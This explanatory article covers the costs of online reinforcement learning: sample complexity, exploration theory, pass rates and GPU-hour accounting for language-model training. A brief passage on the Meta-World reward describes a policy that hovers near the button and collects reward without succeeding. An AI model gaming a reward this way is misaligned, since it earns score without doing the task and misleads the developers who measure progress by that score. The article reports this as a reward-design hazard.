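# The Cost of Online Reinforcement Learning and the Manual Work of Reward Design

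## How online reinforcement learning works and where its costs arise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers use it to train robots to walk and handle objects, to build programs that play games such as Go, and to improve the mathematical and coding abilities of language models. In *online* reinforcement learning, the program gathers its own training data by acting while it trains, so the developer has to run and pay for every attempt, whether in a simulator or on a real machine.

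Supervised learning starts from examples that carry the correct answer, such as a photograph labelled "cat". The label stays correct however much the program changes, and it rules out all other answers at once. Reinforcement learning has neither advantage. The lecture slides *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* distinguish instructive feedback, which indicates the correct action whatever the learner did, from evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on the action taken. If an action scores 3, the program learns only what that action was worth. Another action might have scored 50, but the program would have to try it to find out.

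### One training step

One example of reinforcement learning is training a robot arm to press a button, a task that several research groups have built. One version is in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. At each step, the program receives the *state*, a description of the current situation. In Meta-World, the state is 39 numbers, including the coordinates of the gripper, the objects and the goal (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025, *Meta-World+*). The program responds with an *action* of four numbers, three for the direction and distance of the gripper's next movement and one for its fingers. Training changes the *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions, which is usually a neural network.

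The simulator then moves the arm and computes the new state, and the *reward function*, a formula or short program, scores the step. This continues until the attempt ends, after 200 steps in the version that *Continual World* (2021) uses. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*, or episode. After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm updates the policy. The simplest methods adjust the network's weights to make actions followed by high scores more likely and other actions less likely. The algorithm then collects new rollouts, because the updated policy moves the arm differently and takes it to places that the old batch may not cover.

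The update aims to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, slightly simplified, the return from the first step onwards is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where each r is the reward for one step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 100 points that arrives after a delay of fifty steps adds 100 × 0.99⁵⁰ to the return, or about 60 points. After a delay of a hundred steps it adds about 37. A policy that presses the button sooner therefore earns more.

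People design the reward function, and they have written different ones for much the same button-pressing task. In *Generalizing Object-Centric Task-Axes Controllers using Keypoints* (2021), each step earns 10 times the progress towards the button, plus 10 times the further movement of the button itself, plus 100 for a completed press, minus 0.1 to discourage delay. Each of these components is a *reward term*, and the number that multiplies it is its *reward weight*. (The printed formula reverses the distance term, so it would penalise the arm for approaching. This is presumably a mistake, since the accompanying text uses the phrase "distance improvement".) The formula in *Meta-World* (2019) gives up to 2 points a step for bringing the gripper to the button and, once it is close, up to 8 more for pushing the button in. Both rewards are *dense*, meaning that they score most steps. *OHP-RL*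 (2026), which trains a real arm to press a bell, uses a *sparse* reward, given only for success.

The designer usually cares about a measure simpler than a dense reward, called the *task metric*, which here is the share of attempts in which the arm presses the button. *Continual World* uses the Meta-World rewards only for training and judges the finished policy by success or failure. A policy can collect reward without ever completing the task. Under the Meta-World formula, an arm that hovers just short of the button could collect close to 2 points a step, or nearly 400 undiscounted points over 200 steps, with a success rate of zero.

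A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the developer chooses before training, rather than one learned during it. Examples include the discount factor and the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the network's weights. A *seed* is a number that determines the random values in a run, including the network's initial weights and the policy's random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end very differently, so McLean and colleagues report results over ten seeds.

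The vocabulary applies to language models with little change. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a rollout is a complete answer. The reward often comes once, at the end, from an automatic check. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system at the Chinese company Meituan, divides each training step into generating answers, computing rewards, and updating the model.

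### Reusing old data

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed log, such as recordings of a person steering the arm, and does not act during training. This removes the need for new attempts, but Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point to two difficulties. The logged behaviour may differ from what the developer wants, and the log may contain few examples of the actions that matter. If the operator always approached the button from the left, the log contains no evidence about approaching from the right, and more processing will not add any. An online learner can try the other side. In the formal setting that Chi and colleagues use for online learning, the program carries out K rollouts of H steps each, giving K × H samples, and uses all the earlier rollouts to choose the policy for the next one.

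"Online" means only that the program generates fresh experience. Rawat notes that the term carries no timing constraint and that online training almost always happens in a simulator.

Online methods differ in how long that experience stays useful. An *on-policy* method updates the policy only with data from the current policy, then discards the data. Each update estimates how the current policy's average return would change if its weights changed slightly, and rollouts from an older policy reflect that older policy's average instead. In its Spinning Up course, OpenAI describes on-policy methods as less sample-efficient but more stable, since they directly optimise the performance that the developer cares about. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard choice for training robots in simulation, is on-policy.

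An *off-policy* method can learn from data that a different policy produced. It stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and draws on them repeatedly. Many such methods train a second network to predict the return that will follow from a given action in a given state. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which moves each prediction towards the reward actually received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. This requires only individual recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The physics of the arm does not change when the policy does, so a step recorded an hour ago is as accurate as a new one. Steps can also come from a human demonstrator or a conventional controller, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, though it warns that off-policy methods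 tend to be more complex and less stable.

An algorithm can learn only so much from the same steps. Rybkin and colleagues note that raising the number of updates per step can make performance worse. The network may fit its stored data well but predict badly for the states that the newest policy reaches, and it can also lose some of its ability to keep learning.

In practice, the difference between on-policy and off-policy training is a matter of degree. When training language models, for example, Hu and colleagues include answers from earlier versions of the model that are no more than K updates behind. They correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and they clip extreme ratios. Raising K reduces the time hardware sits idle but makes the training data staler. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*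 (2026) describes the same trade-off for such systems generally.

### Samples, compute and elapsed time

When researchers call a method efficient, they may mean that it needs few samples, little compute, or little elapsed time. *Samples* are attempts, counted in rollouts or in steps, and a method's *sample complexity* is the number it needs to reach a given quality of policy. *Compute* is the processor work of generating the attempts and updating the policy. *Elapsed time*, or wall-clock time, is how long the developer waits.

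A small calculation, using round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how much these can differ. Method A is off-policy and trains with one simulated arm, while Method B is on-policy and trains with 2,048 at once.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 1 million | 40 million |
| Steps per second | 100 | 40,000 |
| Elapsed time | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| Uses of each step in updates | 256 | 4 |
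| Total uses in updates | 256 million | 160 million |

Method B needs forty times as many samples as method A, yet it finishes ten times sooner and does less updating work. This advantage depends on collecting samples quickly. On a single real arm that takes ten steps a second, method A needs about 28 hours and method B about 46 days.

Real algorithms show the same reversal. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared PPO with two methods known for needing few samples: soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. They used 18 simulated control tasks and six seeds. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in fewer steps, but PPO with 2,048 parallel simulations often reached it in less wall-clock time.

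That result depends as much on how people run these algorithms as on the algorithms themselves. SAC and TD-MPC2 each ran on a single simulator, their standard configuration, and the elapsed-time plots emphasise the best of the six runs rather than the average. *FastTD3* (2025) combines an off-policy method with parallel simulation and large batches, and it trained simulated humanoids to walk in less time than PPO did. Off-policy learning can therefore be fast, but it seems to need careful tuning.

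Samples and compute also trade against each other within a single method. Rybkin and colleagues studied the number of updates per new data point, which they write as σ. They found that the amount of data D needed to reach a given performance follows

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where β and α are constants fitted to the task. More updates per data point reduce the need for new data, but only down to a floor, D_min, that the difficulty of the task sets. The compute needed is roughly proportional to the size of the network, the batch size, σ and D multiplied together, and in their experiments it rose with σ. Near the floor, then, extra updates save almost no attempts and still use processor time. Which setting is best depends on the relative price of an attempt and an update, and that differs enormously between a simulator and a real arm.

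The division of compute varies just as much. For simulated robots that learn from camera images, *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) reports that standard methods spend most of their time fitting neural networks and a negligible part on simulation. Language models are close to the opposite case. According to Hu and colleagues, generating answers takes 50 to 80 per cent of each training step. A few answers are also far longer than the rest, with the 99th percentile at more than ten times the median length. In a system that waits for the whole batch, most processors therefore sit idle, at the developer's expense, while the last answers finish.

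### From one run to a finished reward function

The cost of a project is these unit costs scaled by two multipliers. The first is the number of attempts per run, which depends heavily on how long the policy must explore before it finds behaviour worth reinforcing.

The other is the number of runs per finished reward function. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, observes that many reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour, that programs learn from some faster than others, and that a badly designed one can produce unintended behaviour. A designer can seldom tell from the formula which of these will happen, and so proposes a reward, trains a policy, inspects it, and revises the reward. In Devidze's formal version of this *design loop*, the policy carries over from one round to the next. But to see what a revised reward produces on its own, a designer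 has to start again from an untrained policy, preferably with several seeds. If one run takes 10,000 rollouts and the designer tries twelve versions of the reward with five seeds each, the project uses 600,000 rollouts, of which only 50,000 train policies on the version the designer keeps.

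## Why exploration is expensive even for efficient methods

*Exploration* means trying actions whose consequences the learner does not yet know. If the reward is sparse, such as when a robot arm is rewarded only for pressing a button, every rollout scores zero until the arm happens to succeed, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce before then. Much of reinforcement learning theory concerns how many rollouts this search takes and how far a better algorithm can reduce that number.

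### The combination lock

A simple example is a combination lock. Each rollout has H steps, and at each step the learner chooses left or right. One sequence of H choices opens the lock and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0.

A policy that chooses at random gets each step right half the time, so it opens an H-step lock with probability 2^−H. For 20 steps this is 1 in 1,048,576, and the learner needs about a million rollouts on average. For 50 steps it needs about 10¹⁵. A simulator that runs 40,000 steps a second, like the one in the earlier comparison of methods, would finish the 20-step search in about nine minutes, but the 50-step search would take about 45,000 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more steps in the same time.

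Whether a better algorithm can help depends on what the learner observes during a rollout. If it observes nothing until the end, a failed rollout eliminates one sequence and gives no information about the rest, because a sequence that differs from the failed one in a single place is as likely to be correct as any other. By never repeating a sequence, the learner can cut the average search to about half of the 2^H sequences, which is twice as fast as random guessing. No method can do better, because every method gets only zero rewards before its first success. Its choices therefore amount to a list of sequences to try in order, and the correct sequence is equally likely to be anywhere on the list.

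Now suppose the learner can observe the lock click after each correct action and jam after a wrong one. The 50-step lock then takes at most 51 rollouts. In each rollout, the learner repeats the sequence it already knows and tries left at the first unknown step. If the lock jams, the learner goes right at that step in the next rollout. Each failed rollout reveals the correct action at one step, so at most 50 rollouts can fail before the lock opens.

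The click provides information but no reward, and many standard methods don't use it. Before the first success, every rollout has a return of zero, so a method that learns only from rewards and explores by adding randomness to its actions can't learn that jamming at step 40 is better than jamming at step 2. It still needs about 10¹⁵ rollouts. A designer could fix this by rewarding each click, but an algorithm can also use the clicks without any change to the reward.

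### Directed exploration

The main principle of efficient exploration is *optimism*. The learner assumes that any action it has not tried in a given state leads to the best possible return, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. If the action turns out well, the learner gains reward; if not, the estimate falls and the learner tries another action. On the clicking lock, this produces the methodical search just described. The learner follows the known part of the sequence because untried actions lie at its end, each with an assumed return of 1.

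An early algorithm of this kind is E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1998. E3 counts a state as known once the learner has tried each action there often enough to predict its effects. It then searches for a plan that stays within the known states and earns close to the best possible return. If none exists, some other plan must have a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state, and the learner follows that plan. Each state becomes known after a limited number of visits, so exploration eventually stops.

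Later methods replace the division into known and unknown states with a bonus that shrinks gradually as an action is tried. They add this bonus to the action's estimated return to get an *upper confidence bound*, a value that the true return is unlikely to exceed. The bonus typically varies inversely with the square root of the number of tries, so after 100 tries it is a tenth of what it was after one. The gradual decrease matters when results are noisy. If a correct action sometimes jams the lock by accident, a single failure is weak evidence against it, and the learner has to retry it several times before giving up on it.

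For tasks with a limited number of visible states, these methods need a number of rollouts that is *polynomial* in the size of the task. This number grows like a fixed power of H, such as H³, which is much slower growth than 2^H.

### The best possible result for small tasks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the best algorithm can guarantee when the states are few enough to list. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of rollouts is

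SAH³/ε²

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions available in each, and H is the number of steps in a rollout. The rewards for single steps lie between 0 and 1, so returns can reach H. The last symbol, ε, is the permitted shortfall: the average return of the learned policy must, with high probability, come within ε of the best possible.

For a task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, and an allowed shortfall of 10 on returns of up to 100, the formula gives 1,000 × 10 × 100³ / 10², or 10⁸ rollouts. That is 10 billion steps, which would take about three days in the fast simulator and more than thirty years on a real arm running at ten steps a second. Halving the allowed shortfall quadruples the number of rollouts.

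The factor H³ arises because small errors accumulate. Suppose the learner has tried every action n times in every state at every step of the rollout. Each of its estimates of what happens next is slightly wrong, and over H steps the errors can add up to about √(H³/n). To reduce the total to ε, n has to be about H³/ε². Each step has S × A combinations of state and action to try, which gives the formula.

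Zhang and colleagues use an optimistic algorithm. It counts how often each action has led to each next state, builds a model of the task from these counts, and plans with a bonus for rarely tried actions. Earlier algorithms achieved the same rate only after collecting an enormous amount of data. The guarantee for the 2021 version of the same algorithm, for instance, requires about 10¹⁰ rollouts for the task above, a hundred times as many as the newer version. The rate leaves little room for improvement, since other researchers had already proved that no algorithm can beat SAH³/ε² on every task of a given size.

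Zhang and colleagues also note that a learner would need the same order of data even if it could set the simulator to any state. Such a learner doesn't need to explore, because it can test any state directly. So when the states are few and visible, a good algorithm uses most of its data to repeat actions often enough to measure noisy results, and comparatively little to reach unfamiliar states.

All of this concerns the worst case. The lower bound means that at least one task of each size is this hard, but a typical task may be easier. The clicking lock, for example, has two states (still working and jammed), two actions and 50 steps. For a shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives 50 million rollouts, while the simple argument above needed 51. The formula's figure is so much larger mainly because it must also cover tasks whose results are random, unlike the lock's.

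Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms often perform much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest, and they prove sharper bounds for easier tasks. When a task has almost no randomness, the main term in their bound nearly disappears. For the clicking lock, the remainder is about 100,000 rollouts, which is much closer but still two thousand times too many.

The bound can also be too optimistic. It applies to algorithms that explore deliberately and keep separate records for every state. PPO in its usual form does neither, and on the clicking lock it could easily do worse than this worst-case bound.

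### Large state spaces

Few practical tasks have only 1,000 states. In Meta-World, the learner controlling the arm receives 39 numbers at each step, and rounding each to ten levels would give 10³⁹ states. No learner could visit them all once, let alone often enough to measure anything. A learner therefore has to generalise, using what happened in the states it visited to predict what would happen in others.

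This works only if the states have something in common, and the theory has to assume what that is. Without such an assumption, a large task can always contain a silent combination lock. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the proposed assumptions, most of which replace the factor S × A with a smaller number that describes the complexity of the task.

The best-known example is linear structure, where a list of d numbers, the *features*, describes each combination of state and action. The reward and the probability of each possible next state must be weighted sums of those features. According to Steier, an optimistic algorithm then needs about d³H⁴/ε² rollouts. With 20 features, and H and ε as before, this comes to 8 × 10⁹ rollouts. That is more than the 1,000-state task needed, but it does not increase with the number of states, even if there are 10³⁹ of them.

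Other measures, such as the *Bellman rank*, cover a wider range of tasks. A learner with many candidate predictions of future return can test each one against the reward and next state that follow. The Bellman rank is roughly the number of essentially different situations in which the learner must run this test to rule out every wrong candidate. If the rank is low, a few well-chosen policies are enough to rule them out, however many states there are.

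It is hard to tell whether real tasks satisfy these assumptions. Steier warns that applying the linear bounds to features from an arbitrary neural network can create false confidence, because the rewards and transitions may not be linear in those features. The survey suggests fitting the predictions to data from a random policy and checking whether the errors on fresh data grow with the length of the task. If they do, the features are inadequate. For a typical robot policy, then, the theory explains why learning is possible but gives no usable estimate of how much exploration it requires.

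The number of samples needed can also change abruptly with the assumption. Researchers have studied a condition weaker than full linear structure, where only the optimal values are linear in the features. An optimal value is the best return that any policy could obtain from a given state, or from a given state and first action. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane et al., 2022) summarises the results. If both kinds of optimal value are linear, the learner needs a number of samples polynomial in d, whatever the number of states and actions. If only one kind is linear, this remains true for a small, fixed number of actions, but the requirement can become exponential once there are more actions than features.

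### Few samples but too much computation

Even when a few samples are enough to find a good policy, computing that policy from them may take too long. Kane and colleagues (2022) gave the first proof of such a gap for reinforcement learning with linear values. They consider tasks with two actions, deterministic transitions, and optimal state and action values that are linear in d features. Polynomially many samples are enough for these tasks, but no algorithm can find a good policy in polynomial time unless the problem classes NP and RP are the same. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of error. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

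The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a reinforcement learning task. In 3-SAT, the solver must set true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one must hold. Each state in the task is a complete setting of the variables. The learner is shown a clause that the current setting violates and chooses which of its three variables to flip. (A small change reduces the three actions to two.) At least one of the flips always brings the setting closer to a solution, but the learner isn't told which. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. Running out of steps earns a reward only with a tiny probability, so a learner that makes a reasonable number of attempts receives only zero rewards. A learner that reliably found good policies for such tasks would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

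The same construction shows that the difficulty lies in the computation between queries, not in the number of samples. Kane and colleagues let the algorithm query any state directly. With unlimited processor time, it could find a setting that satisfies every clause it has seen and query that state. Either the setting solves the puzzle, or the query reveals a new clause. The list of clauses is fairly short, so the process ends after few queries.

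This result requires noisy rewards. When rewards are deterministic, an existing algorithm can solve such tasks in time proportional to d × H. A guaranteed minimum gap between the best and second-best actions can also make the computation feasible.

Ruling out polynomial-time algorithms still leaves room for algorithms that are only slightly slower than polynomial. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger lower bound in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. For tasks with three actions, the running time must grow exponentially in roughly the fourth root of d or of H, whichever is smaller. Known algorithms take time exponential in d or in √H, so this bound is fairly close to what is achievable. For tasks with a very large number of features, the paper also proves a bound that nearly matches the √H figure.

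This stronger result relied on a stronger assumption, the randomised form of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 for which no randomised algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn). In October 2026, OpenAI proved the ordinary form of the hypothesis false. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time of roughly

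2^(n log log n / √(log n))

which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. A second refutation followed in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one a month later. The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic are both deterministic. A deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one, so the randomised form of the hypothesis is false too.

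The exponential lower bound for reinforcement learning therefore no longer has a proof, but Fortnow points out that the consequences of a failed hypothesis may still hold. No one appears to have turned the new algorithm into a fast method for reinforcement learning. A slightly weaker hypothesis might also restore almost the same bound, because the new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of √(log n), and the 2023 theorem already ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent. If 3-SAT still needs time 2^(n/(log n)^k) for some fixed k, most of the argument would seem to hold. But researchers have had only weeks to test such an assumption, compared with decades for the original.

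The earlier result, which assumes only that NP and RP differ, is unaffected because the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial. The 2022 paper also contained a somewhat stronger bound that relied on the refuted hypothesis, so that bound has lost its support too. The refutation does not speed up any actual computation. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

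Like the lower bounds on samples, these papers have limited relevance for someone training a robot, because their tasks are designed to encode a hard puzzle. Pressing a button with a robot arm is presumably not such a task. The papers do rule out a general-purpose algorithm that is fast on every task with linear optimal values, if NP and RP differ.

### Learning only from the final outcome

When the only reward is a single score at the end of a rollout, as it often is for language models, the learner must work out which of its many actions deserve credit for the result, a problem called *credit assignment*. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning from a single final score often does not take far more data than learning from a reward at every step.

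The analysis uses a quantity called *coverability*, which measures how well one fixed dataset could represent everything that any policy might do at a given step. It is the smallest number C for which some dataset exists such that no policy visits any combination of state and action more than C times as often as that combination appears in the data. A low value means that different policies mostly visit the same combinations.

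The two combination locks are at opposite extremes of coverability. The clicking lock has only four combinations of state and action, so a dataset that contains them in equal shares achieves C = 4 or lower. In the silent lock, situations differ only in the sequence of actions so far. There are 2^H complete sequences, and each has a policy that always produces it. No dataset can give every sequence a share larger than 1/2^H, so the coverability is 2^H.

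Chen and colleagues prove that about C·d·H³/ε² rollouts are enough with outcome-only feedback. Here d measures the complexity of the functions the learner uses to model rewards and returns, and the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is only about H times the number in a comparable guarantee for per-step rewards. For the clicking lock, giving up per-step rewards therefore multiplies the number of rollouts in the guarantee by perhaps fifty, whereas it would multiply the number needed by random play by 10¹⁵.

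The algorithm again relies on optimism. It considers many ways of dividing the final scores among the steps, together with possible predictions of future return. Among the combinations that fit the recorded scores well, it picks one that predicts a high return and acts on it. It has to choose the division and the predictions jointly, because first fitting a model of the per-step rewards and then exploring with that model can fail. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the fitted model keeps sending the learner to places that reveal nothing new, so the learner stays stuck however much data it collects.

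They also found tasks in which outcome-only feedback requires exponentially more rollouts than per-step feedback. In their example, which has only two steps, the learner knows in advance how the state will change, but the rewards depend on d hidden numbers. A known algorithm needs about d²/ε² rollouts if it sees a separate reward for each step, while every algorithm needs exponentially many in d if it sees only the total. Summing the rewards loses information, and the total is as hard to learn from as a score that stays flat almost everywhere and rises only near one hidden target. Sparse feedback can therefore require many rollouts even when each rollout is short.

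For language models, the positive result seems to offer little unless something restricts the policies that the learner considers. Writing text is deterministic, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and Chen and colleagues have a simpler algorithm for deterministic tasks. But the state is the whole text so far, just as the state in the silent lock is the whole sequence of actions, so without such a restriction the coverability of writing is astronomically large.

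### How a pretrained model changes the search

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. A learner that started by choosing tokens at random would practically never produce a correct proof, or even a grammatical sentence. But developers first train language models to imitate large amounts of human text, so after this *pretraining* a model already gives most of its probability to plausible answers.

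A better starting policy makes the silent 50-step combination lock much easier to open, even with the same algorithm. A policy that chooses at random opens it about once in 10¹⁵ rollouts. A policy that picks the correct action 90 per cent of the time at each step opens it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 194 rollouts. At 80 per cent per step, the rate is about once in 70,000 rollouts.

*Coverage* is how much probability the starting model gives to the behaviour it has to learn. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures it with a coefficient. This is the largest ratio, across all possible answers, between an answer's probability under the best policy and its probability under the starting model. If the best policy always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gives it once in 500 attempts, the coefficient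 is 500. Informally, the coefficient is the number of answers one must draw from the starting model before a good one appears by chance, so a lower coefficient means better coverage. Unlike coverability, which describes a task and a set of policies, the coefficient depends on the model that training starts from.

Foster and colleagues separately count the answers drawn from the model and the answers that receive a score. Ordinary methods score the answers they draw, so poor coverage makes both numbers large. Active exploration can avoid much of the scoring. For one existing method, the number of scores needed depends on the complexity of the model's features and is polynomial even when coverage is poor, but no one knows how to carry out the method's updates efficiently.

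Drawing answers is harder to avoid. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must either draw a number of answers roughly equal to the coverage coefficient, up to certain limits, or get scores for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text. One of the limits comes from the penalty that training usually imposes on straying far from the starting model, which also caps the coefficient. The proof uses a single hidden answer that earns a high reward and that the starting model rarely gives. The algorithm can keep drawing from the starting model until the answer appears, or it can search for a setting of the model's parameters that makes the answer likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

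The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to the best possible result for both the number of answers drawn and the number scored. It draws many answers from the starting model but requests a score only when an answer's features differ enough from those of answers already scored, so the number of scores stays modest however many answers it draws. The number of draws still grows with the coverage coefficient, as the lower bound requires.

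How much SpannerSampling saves depends on whether generating answers or scoring them takes more resources. It could save a great deal if people do the scoring or if each check takes an hour of testing, but it would help much less in a system like Meituan's, where generating the answers uses the most resources. The proofs for SpannerSampling cover a simplified model that adjusts a fixed set of features, similar to a network in which only the last layer learns, and a full network may behave differently.

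If we also assume that the best policy has a simple form, token by token, then the starting model needs to cover only single tokens, which is much easier than covering whole answers. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the starting model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is then only about 1 in 38,000, but an algorithm that can return to a partly written answer and explore from there has to find only one token at a time. Foster and colleagues prove their result under this assumption, but it is unclear how often it holds in practice.

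### Success rates and groups of attempts

For a task with a simple pass-or-fail check, the practical counterpart of coverage is the *pass rate*, the share of the model's attempts that succeed. Many training methods for language models generate a group of answers to the same question and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, they all equal the average, and the group contributes nothing to the update even though the developer paid to generate it.

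If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a pass rate of 2 per cent, a group of 64 attempts has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one success. With a pass rate of 0.01 per cent, the chance is 0.6 per cent, so about 156 out of 157 groups contain no success and are wasted.

| Pass rate | Chance of a success in 8 attempts | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
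|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | about 30,000 |

Larger groups help most in the middle of this range. At a 10 per cent pass rate, a group of eight attempts already contains a success more often than not, while at 0.01 per cent even a group of 64 almost never does. Very high pass rates cause the same problem, because a group in which every answer succeeds also gives the method nothing to compare. People who build training tasks therefore consider pass rates when they choose problems.

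The calculation applies to one question at a time, and an average over many questions doesn't show how the successes are distributed among them. Suppose a model's average pass rate is 2 per cent. If it solves every question 2 per cent of the time, 73 per cent of the groups of 64 contain a success. If it always solves one question in fifty and never solves the others, only 2 per cent of the groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from those groups because they contain no failures. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which existing models had good coverage of the tasks of interest, but a developer still has to measure coverage question by question.

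A policy with a low pass rate also needs the most rollouts per success at the start of training. A policy that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step opens the 50-step lock once in 194 rollouts. If training on its first successes raises this accuracy to 95 per cent, it opens the lock once in 13 rollouts, and at 99 per cent it succeeds in three rollouts out of five. By then, search is no longer the main bottleneck. A policy that starts at 50 per cent per step could improve in the same way, but it needs about 10¹⁵ rollouts to find its first success.

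## What a reinforcement-learning run costs in practice

Before language models, the largest reinforcement-learning runs were expensive mainly because they needed many attempts. In 2015, DeepMind described a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games, training separately on each for about 38 days' worth of play. In 2017, the company's AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days.

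A language model can learn from far fewer attempts because pretraining gives it better coverage, but each attempt takes more compute and time. A model with billions of parameters may have to generate thousands of tokens, one after another, before it receives a score.

### One training step

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of how they used processor time in *CantoneseLLM v2*. They adapted two open Qwen3 models to reason and answer in Cantonese, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which only about 3 billion are used for any one token. The training ended with two stages of reinforcement learning, the first on school arithmetic and the second on six kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and following instructions.

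In each step of the second stage, the current model generates 192 answers, and a set of programs scores them. Another pass through the network then computes the probability of every token in those answers. The system uses these probabilities to adjust the weights, then copies the new weights into the software that generates the next batch.

The table compares the two stages. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The last row is the total processor time divided by the number of rollouts.

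| | 8B model, arithmetic | 30B model, arithmetic | 8B model, six tasks | 30B model, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit (tokens) | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Rollouts | 19,200 | 19,200 | 76,800 | 57,600 |
| Time spent generating | 37% | 23% | 81% | 87% |
| GPU-hours | 11 | 33 | 430 | 1,223 |
| GPU-seconds per rollout | 2 | 6 | 20 | 76 |

In the arithmetic stage, updates took 41 per cent of the larger model's running time, more than generating answers did. In the second stage, the answers were longer, and each rollout used ten to twelve times as much processor time. A typical step for the larger model took 889 seconds, including 770 for generation. Its answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the length limit, and waiting for these took up most of the elapsed time. Scoring took very little time, at least for arithmetic, where it added about 11 seconds over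 the 150-step run.

Many of the possible tasks would have taught the model nothing. Before the second stage, Cheng and colleagues tried the larger model on 13,225 tasks, mostly eight times each. It never solved 28 per cent of them and always solved 18 per cent. They removed both groups and estimate that this cut the cost of rollouts by 46 per cent without losing any useful signal. That estimate is slightly optimistic, because a model that fails a task eight times may still solve it often enough to learn from it. The check took about 97,000 rollouts, more than either of the training runs that followed.

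The two stages used 1,697 GPU-hours across both models. This equals the sum of the four runs in the table, so it apparently excludes that check. Three failed attempts at the larger model's second stage used another 775 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 2,472. In the first, the variety of the model's answers collapsed, even though its validation reward climbed higher than in any later attempt. The second was more stable but still lost much of its variety, and the third ran out of memory after two steps. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the successful runs would cost about $5,100, and the total with the failed attempts would be about $7,400.

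Cheng and colleagues put the other training stages at 327 GPU-hours combined, about a fifth of the time used for the successful reinforcement learning. But their table lists 283 GPU-hours for fine-tuning on examples and preferences, plus 302 hours on Google's TPU chips for further pretraining. The arithmetic stage took exactly 44 GPU-hours, the difference between 327 and 283, so they may have counted that stage twice and left out the TPUs. If an hour on either kind of chip counts the same, reinforcement learning took about three times as many hours as the other stages, rather than five times. Neither comparison includes the original pretraining of Qwen3, which presumably took far more computation than everything else.

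### Hours and arithmetic operations

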